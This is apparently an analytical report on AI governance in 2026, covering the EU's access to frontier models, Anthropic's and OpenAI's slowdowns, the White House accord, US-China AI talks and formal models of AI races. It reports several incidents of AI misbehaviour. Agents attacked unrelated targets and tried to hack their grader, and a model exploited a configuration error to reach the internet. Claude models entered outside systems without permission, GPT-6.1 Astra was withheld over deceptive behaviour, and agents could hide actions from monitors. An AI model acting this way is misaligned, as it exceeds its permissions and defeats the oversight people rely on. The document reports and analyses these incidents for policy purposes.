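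Europe's attempt to test Mythos shows how hard it can be to get access to a model. In the spring Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. But The Next Web wrote in June that the AI Act had no mechanism to make an American company share its most powerful model with European regulators.

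Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic gave the model to selected partners. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, ENISA had waited five months since the announcement of Mythos Preview, but only about a week for GPT-6 Astra. The new powers under the AI Act may have helped, since Anthropic gave access within six weeks of the start of enforcement. But Anthropic had already agreed in principle in June, and the Act gives the power to inspect a model to the Commission, not ENISA.

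Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in the spring, months before ENISA could test Mythos 5. The institute could offer developers a team experienced in testing frontier models, which may have mattered more than legal authority. One comparison can't establish that, and Britain's close security ties with the United States probably helped too.

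The EU's advantage is the size of its market. CEPS (2026), the Brussels think tank where Arnal works, says Europe could use trade and market access to shape how companies release dangerous models. Italy's ban suggests this can work, since OpenAI answered one national regulator's objections within a month. A threat to close the market is credible only while the company would lose more by leaving than by complying, and it weakens as Europeans become dependent on the product.

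Building models in Europe would reduce that dependence. The Next Web reported that the delay over Mythos had already led the bank BNP Paribas and Mistral to start work on a European alternative. In April the European Commission asked a group of experts how Europe could develop its own frontier models and strengthen its access to other countries' models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the American restrictions of June as part of a wider shift towards treating access to frontier AI as a security matter. If other governments respond by funding their own developers, restrictions meant to protect the American lead could add competitors to the race, though a new developer would need years and many chips to reach the frontier.

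## OpenAI and Anthropic slow their own work

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their development without a government order. Most of the restrictions in the United States, China and Europe had applied to finished models, but some of the companies' own measures applied to training and internal use, where a delay should have more effect on the next model.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

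In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing, which means improving capabilities more slowly without stopping development (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Employees of frontier labs had already signed an open letter asking for the ability to do this. Mowshowitz supported them in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that companies and governments must prepare to slow down before they need to.

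Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The agents did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

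He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. Current models sometimes deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens and how to prevent it. He believes an extra year or two of such work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some agreements would need government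 help for legal reasons, presumably because competitors that agree to slow down could break antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, objects that companies should not police themselves. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. Until they do, Anthropic has a say in what its evaluators publish, and it has made cuts to METR's assessment.

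### Whether the American lead would survive

Amodei says that the United States can keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Whether he is right depends on what Chinese developers do in the meantime. If American companies worked at half speed for a year and Chinese companies carried on as before, the lead would shrink by six months. In general, Americans cannot gain more time than the length of their lead unless China slows down too.

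A lead of four to eight months is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants. Even with an eight-month lead, the United States would need to slow China by four months to gain one extra year and still finish level. To gain two years from a four-month lead, it would need to slow China by 20 months. The true figures may be lower, because slower American progress would also give Chinese labs less to copy.

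Amodei returned to this problem in his second essay, published on 30 November. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, and wants to keep export controls while the two countries cooperate on safety.

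The AI Futures Project considers this far too optimistic. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead. The project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment research needs, and nobody has good evidence on that.

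### OpenAI stops some of its training

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei's first essay. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for the latest models it meant to release. Some of this work had already restarted when OpenAI made the announcement, but the company kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Smaller runs continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

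OpenAI said it paused because of the break-in at Hugging Face and because tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, 16 days after the pause was announced.

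OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause covered its most capable models. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and barred internet access during frontier training. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use resumed as well, so the pause must have covered that too.

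| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, with the largest run still on hold |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| Week before 28 September | Paused training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 23 October | Announced that training had resumed |
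| Mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 |

The second pause lasted between four and eleven days. OpenAI announced that it had ended 22 days late, so outsiders relying on the company's announcements, including a rival deciding whether to slow down too, would have thought the pause lasted about a month.

Even if each pause had stopped all of OpenAI's research, the two together would have delayed its development by no more than 25 days. The true delay was probably much shorter, because smaller runs continued in August and researchers could presumably use older models in September. The hold on the largest run might have caused a longer delay, but the length of the hold is not public.

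The new safeguards could slow OpenAI down for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If that applied to all its research computing, the same chips would do only 83 percent as much research. Scott Alexander equates ten times the computing power with one to two years of progress. By that measure, the one-time delay would be about 29 to 58 days, or 15 to 30 days if monitoring covered half of the computing. But better monitoring might prevent incidents that would force another pause.

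### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with its training still paused, OpenAI said it would delay the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), Jain said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

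Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release. The next dated release was GPT-6.2, in mid-November. Under either account, customers waited about seven weeks after the announcement for a better model.

Release dates show no slowdown. GPT-6.2 came out about 73 days after GPT-6 Astra, while the two previous gaps between OpenAI's general releases were 77 and 56 days. But Altman had said the August pause would affect later models, so GPT-6.2 may have come too early to show the effect. OpenAI could also use what it learned from GPT-6.1 in its successor, in which case withholding GPT-6.1 lost the company some sales but did little to slow its research.

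Commercial pressure did not prevent these decisions. OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion over the same period. 刘 also reports that some online commentators said a company whose training run is going badly could call the delay a safety measure. That is less likely here because the break-in and the internet access were real incidents, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the real reason for a delay.

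Reuters reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems), found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Amodei's second essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Unlike the June executive order, the law would let the government block a company from training or using a model internally, as well as from releasing it. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

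Amodei also announced measures that Anthropic was taking on its own:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.
- It paused general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved.
- It would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future capabilities.

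The pretraining delay and the 14-day wait directly affect development, but the pause in general release does not, because Anthropic can keep using an unreleased model after the 14 days. By itself, the release pause could free some chips for research. It also widens the gap between what the company has and what the public can see, which was the main concern in *Beware delaying public deployment*.

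Anthropic delayed pretraining to give itself time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Anthropic's staffing changes may matter more than the delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley points out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. By the square-root rule that Cotra uses, losing 10 percent of research labour (an invented figure) would slow progress in methods by about 5 percent, or about nine days over six months. The rule assumes that the researchers who move take their share of AI assistance with them.

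### From six weeks to two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, based on its model of how progress speeds up as AI takes over more research. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic delays one training run while the rest of its research continues.

A much simpler calculation than the project's own shows how 42 days can shrink this far:

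1. The next model starts pretraining 42 days late, so it is ready about 42 days late.
2. In the meantime, researchers keep running experiments, improving their methods and training existing models further. They can use the better methods in the delayed run.
3. For those 42 days they work with the older model, so they lose only the extra help that the new one would have given them.

Let u be the factor by which the new model would raise research labour compared with the older one. Under the square-root rule,

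days of progress in methods lost = 42 × (1 − 1/√u)

| Extra help from the new model | Days lost |
|---|---|
| 10% (u = 1.1) | 2.0 |
| 15% (u = 1.15) | 2.8 |
| 25% (u = 1.25) | 4.4 |
| 50% (u = 1.5) | 7.7 |
| 100% (u = 2) | 12.3 |
| All research stops | 42 |

If a new model adds 10 to 15 percent to research labour, the estimate is about the same as the one from the project's simulation. These values of u are invented, so the match does not confirm either figure. The estimate depends on how much each new model improves on the last. If a model doubled research labour, waiting six weeks for it would set research back by almost two weeks.

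The delay could also be close to zero. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. If they normally take the same share of Anthropic's, Anthropic would have about 10 percent more computing power for experiments during the six weeks. The square-root rule weights computing power and labour equally, so the extra computing power would make up for the loss of a model that adds 10 percent to labour.

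The estimate would be too low if the delayed model were the first to have dangerous capabilities. Those capabilities would then arrive nearly six weeks late, minus whatever time the extra research made up. If there is a 10 percent chance of this and the delay is otherwise 2.5 days, the average delay is about 6.5 days, although the median is still 2.5. The estimate would also be too low if every later pretraining run started six weeks late because each had to wait for the one before.

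Rivals matter here too. If OpenAI would have developed the dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay might not change the date at all.

Amodei can reasonably answer that Anthropic delayed the run to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of work on protecting the weights could be worthwhile even if capabilities arrived no later than they otherwise would have. But he cannot easily claim both that the delay is a large competitive sacrifice and that it barely slows progress. If continued research makes up nearly all of the lost time, Anthropic gives up little of its lead and gives the world little extra time.

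### Why a 14-day wait could do more

The 14-day wait is shorter than the pretraining delay, but Anthropic would repeat it with every frontier model. Each wait slows the research that produces the next model, and these effects accumulate as AI does more of the research.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model. They measured the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), whereas Lifland measured the delay to earlier milestones.

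| Measure | Milestone | Projected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
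| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

These results all come from versions of one model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They also assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid automation. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic promised a 14-day wait as an experiment, and only for models that advance the frontier. If it exempted minor upgrades, its researchers could use a nearly equivalent model during most waits.

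Even the 60-day wait would gain only about four months, much less than the year or two that Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14-day wait, comparing the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days, and research would continue throughout.

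The AI Futures Project prefers to limit computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping the share of computing used for capabilities research at 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid phase of AI self-improvement by about a year. Independent auditors would check how each company used its chips. In one example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. A cap works faster than a waiting period because it takes away chips that researchers are already using.

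elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine them if politics allowed. Either could matter soon. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

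### How rivals responded

Amodei's first essay came out on Saturday 12 September, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported it in principle. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, also names Microsoft's chief executive as a supporter. Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed slowing down. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, so it would probably lose sales in a slowdown.

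There is much less evidence that these companies changed their pace.

| Developer | Evidence since September | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A short training pause, a withheld model, then GPT-6.2 | Slowed briefly |
| Google DeepMind | Steady progress reported in October; by late November its head credited AI with a large part of recent gains | Steady, perhaps faster |
| xAI | Public support for pacing, but no known pause | Unclear |
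| Meta | Not among the companies that Parekh lists as agreeing | Unclear |
| Chinese labs | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 in November | No visible slowdown |

OpenAI's pause came shortly after Altman endorsed pacing, but the company attributed it to the model that had reached the internet, so OpenAI might have paused even without Amodei's essay. The Chinese releases are weak evidence about pace, since Alibaba and Z.ai must have done much of the work before September. Nobody can yet know how rivals will respond to Anthropic's pretraining delay, which became public on 30 November and will last until January.

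Anthropic's shares, which it had recently sold to the public at $83, rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report that Parekh relays. One morning's prices are weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that markets force companies to race at full speed.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests how one company's restraint could put more pressure on the others. The company would stop training frontier models, and perhaps smaller capabilities research too, on terms that suited it. It would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If its rivals did not follow, it would resume training, and its losses would be limited. Anthropic's delay is also unilateral and temporary, but Amodei did not tie its length to what other companies do.

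Irving was answering Scott Alexander, who opposes unilateral pauses. Alexander thinks it is easier to persuade a company to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. Irving disagrees, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. OpenAI's 22-day silence about restarting its training supports his view. But his own proposal has a similar weakness, because the company that paused first would also have to judge whether the others had followed.

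OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that might be easier to check. It uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki published a graph showing that pretraining had improved much faster over the past year or so. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

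He acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses progress made outside pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) would welcome such a limit but consider other methods better, partly because companies could game it. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and its predictions of ordinary text would make it look less capable than it was. A company could also get ahead within the limit through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI had paused in August.

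## The White House accord and the talks with China

Amodei's plan for pacing needed the US government's help, first with an agreement among American companies and later with one between the United States and China. President Trump had a chance to work on both in September 2026, when Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from the 23rd to the 25th and the heads of the leading AI companies came to the White House on the 29th.

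Within two days of Amodei's first essay, Trump had already told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive, and expected no important safety law or global cooperation before a major incident.

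### A channel for AI incidents

The two governments had spent months preparing to talk. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two countries planned their first dialogue on AI under Trump's administration. Before the two leaders met in September, American officials announced plans for an incident line, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology.

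The White House fact sheet on the visit, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), lists two results. Officials will exchange views on risks and benefits in a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the two countries will set up a communication channel for AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so the dialogue covers AI in general, not just AI that far exceeds human abilities. China announced the same two results but used the term AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Both governments called the November meeting the "next" one, so officials had probably already held a first round.

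The announcements did not define an incident. One possibility is a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July, but with a Chinese target. If an American company's AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital without anyone's instructions, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack by the United States. Washington could call quickly to explain what had happened. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

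A channel like this helps after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't delay any training or release. It could still make a slowdown easier to negotiate later, because the officials would already know each other. Kelly and her co-authors argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first crisis. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that the summit produced few breakthroughs and that Trump and Xi planned to meet twice more in 2026.

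### Four kinds of control and no speed limit

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump signed an executive order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

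Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. In Anthropic's case, Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission four times. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that its models don't break into other systems.
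2. **Internal checks.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. **Outside audits.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

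The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into law, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. At an event that day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

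In some ways the accord is broader than the June executive order, because it also covers training and includes biological and chemical risks. But it doesn't limit how fast companies improve their models, require them to wait before using a new model in research, or set a level of danger at which they must stop training.

The controls could still slow a company that found a serious problem, as when security flaws led OpenAI to pause training that month. But under the accord, each company decides whether it needs to pause to fix a problem.

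The accord set no limit on the pace of AI development, which helps explain how Amodei and Huang could both sign it. They had publicly disagreed about slowing down earlier that month, and the accord did not require either to change his position. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu interprets as declaring the job done.

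The accord's outside audits are its closest match to the embedded evaluators in Amodei's own plan, but the accord is much less specific about who the auditors should be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the deal has a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments, so it would benefit from strict rules about who may carry them out. Her concern is still reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Even METR had to accept Anthropic's cuts to its published assessment.

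Internal checks have a different weakness, which is that executives can ignore them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI's staff had noticed the danger but could not make their managers act. A board committee that heard directly from such staff might have helped, if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

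### Trump's reasons for refusing

By the time the executives signed, Trump had twice ruled out working with China on AI. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared fears about AI to climate change, which he considers a hoax. He also said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". On cooperation, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

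On the morning of 29 September, Trump repeated his refusal to work with Xi on governing AI, arguing that it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), which also covered the accord, still described this as his position on 2 October.

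House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument about domestic rules. The day before the signing, he said that the United States needed neither a moratorium nor heavy regulation "because we'll lose the race to China". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, however, 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73 percent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

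Trump cited the size of the American lead in rejecting both a slowdown at home and cooperation with China. The lead is a poor reason to reject a slowdown, because a country that is far ahead can slow down alone for a while and still be ahead. It is a better reason to refuse a deal with China, because the leader has less to fear from its rival and less to gain by restraining it.

Johnson's warning makes more sense if the lead is small, because a country that is only slightly ahead would soon lose its lead by slowing down alone. But such a country can't slow down for long unless its rival does too, so a small lead also strengthens the case for a deal, which Johnson did not mention.

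Trump's position is more consistent if it rests on his view of the danger. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax sees no benefit in slowing down, so even a small drawback is a reason to refuse. If so, his disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how dangerous AI is, and better estimates of China's progress would do little to settle it.

Trump's words about opening up to each other also fit sharing technology better than a joint slowdown. Two countries could agree to slow down without exchanging any models, though they would need some way to check each other's data centres, and inspectors might learn secrets there. American officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying American models would have good reason to worry about that.

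### What a joint slowdown would do to the lead

Whether an agreement would hurt the United States depends on what it limits. The American lead can be measured in months of progress at full speed. If the United States works at a share v_US of full speed and China at a share v_CN, then after T months

new lead = old lead − (v_CN − v_US) × T

The table applies this to leads of four and eight months, the low and high values used earlier for 2026. Under a ceiling, American companies stop at their current level, and Chinese companies continue at full speed until they reach that level.

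| What happens over a year | Lead that starts at 4 months | Lead that starts at 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country slows down | 4 months | 8 months |
| Both work at half speed | 4 months | 8 months |
| Only the United States works at half speed | China leads by 2 months | 2 months |
| Both agree to half speed, but China secretly works at full speed for three months | 2.5 months | 6.5 months |
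| Both accept a ceiling at the current American level | None | None |

Trump's objection is correct for a ceiling, which would let China catch up, but not for an equal slowdown that both countries respect. At half speed, China would need twice as long to reach the level American companies have today.

The United States therefore has a reason to prefer an equal slowdown, which would keep China in second place. China has a reason to prefer a ceiling, which would end the American lead. These preferences could change if both governments feared the technology more than they feared each other.

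An equal slowdown would also be very hard to verify. METR's team could only roughly estimate Anthropic's pace even from inside the company, and an inspector in Beijing would probably have less access. Chips are easier to count than progress is to measure, so some proposals limit computing power instead.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, published one of the most detailed proposals. The treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would cover any cluster of chips with at least the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. MIRI chose a threshold that would leave out most household and personal use. A technical body would track chips, evaluate models and oversee limits on research. In an emergency, its director could change key thresholds for up to thirty days.

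The United States and China would initially form the treaty's executive council, whose decisions would have to be unanimous. Because the council must approve inspections of suspected violations, either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own data centres. Unanimity might make the treaty easier to sign, but it would weaken the protection against cheating that the leading country needs most.

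### What China has offered

Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". The two positions do differ, but Xi's remark did not include an offer to slow development. In announcing the dialogue, China likewise promised only an exchange of views.

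Before the visit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. In July China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. The commentators also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened at the summit. Someone who believes this would see an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to protect a shrinking lead.

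American officials were also suspicious. Asia Times expected intellectual property near the top of the agenda, and that month US security agencies made their accusations about distillation. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) concluded before the visit that each country saw the other as the problem. This distrust is an obstacle to any agreement, but an incident channel requires much less trust than a joint slowdown, which may be why the two governments could agree on a channel.

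### How American officials used the rivalry

American officials did not treat competition with China the same way at every step.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How officials treated the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump cancelled the signing of the first order on pre-release review | As a reason to avoid restraint at home |
| July | Officials prepared talks with China | As a risk to discuss |
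| 13–14 September | Trump rejected the chief executives' call for a slowdown | As a reason to avoid restraint at home |
| 25 September | The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel | As a source of accidents to manage together |
| 26–29 September | Trump rejected both brakes and joint governance | As a reason to avoid restraint at home and with China |
| 29 September | Trump and six executives signed the accord | The accord set controls but no limit on pace |
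| 11 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun | As a risk to discuss |

Officials were willing to talk to China about accidents but did not publicly propose slowing down together. A government can race and still want to prevent a misunderstanding. Trump's remark that the United States already works with Xi's government "in so many ways" suggests that he saw no contradiction between racing and talking.

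*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, carried Bessent's announcement in November. Bessent had reportedly supported the order on pre-release review, so he may be more open to safety measures than Trump. His announcement shows that the dialogue survived Trump's remarks in September, but it is not evidence that the two governments have discussed limits on development.

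Senate talks between Republicans and Democrats on an AI bill had stalled by the end of September. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans involved, hoped to "move forward with it" after the midterm elections in November. On 30 November Amodei was still asking for a law on pacing. The three bills he supported by name are meant to limit China's access to chips and would not slow American developers.

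## What formal models of AI races predict

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said that none of them could slow down alone, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) record in *Who Can Say No?*. President Trump refused to slow AI development nationwide while the United States was ahead of China. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races, which help show what would have to be true for these positions to make sense. Most of these models cover how fast and how carefully developers build their next AI system, whereas Commey's model of withholding starts with a finished one.

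### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

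A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, μ, is high when skill matters more than cutting corners.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

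s = μ / (e × n)

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (e × (n − 1) + 1). If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. In all three cases, s can't go above 1.

For example, suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, with μ = 1. If both know this, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. With any more caution, the leader's score would fall below 0.5, which the second team could reach by dropping all its precautions. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would choose 0.4, for a risk of 60 percent. If neither team knew either capability, both would choose 0.5, for a risk of 50 percent.

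The next table averages over all the capabilities that chance might give the teams.

| Teams, enmity and importance of skill | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

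Adding teams always raises the risk when teams know either nobody's capability or everybody's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters a lot. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Compared with teams knowing only their own capabilities, knowing their rivals' as well increases the risk when enmity is high but can reduce it when enmity is low, as the last row shows.

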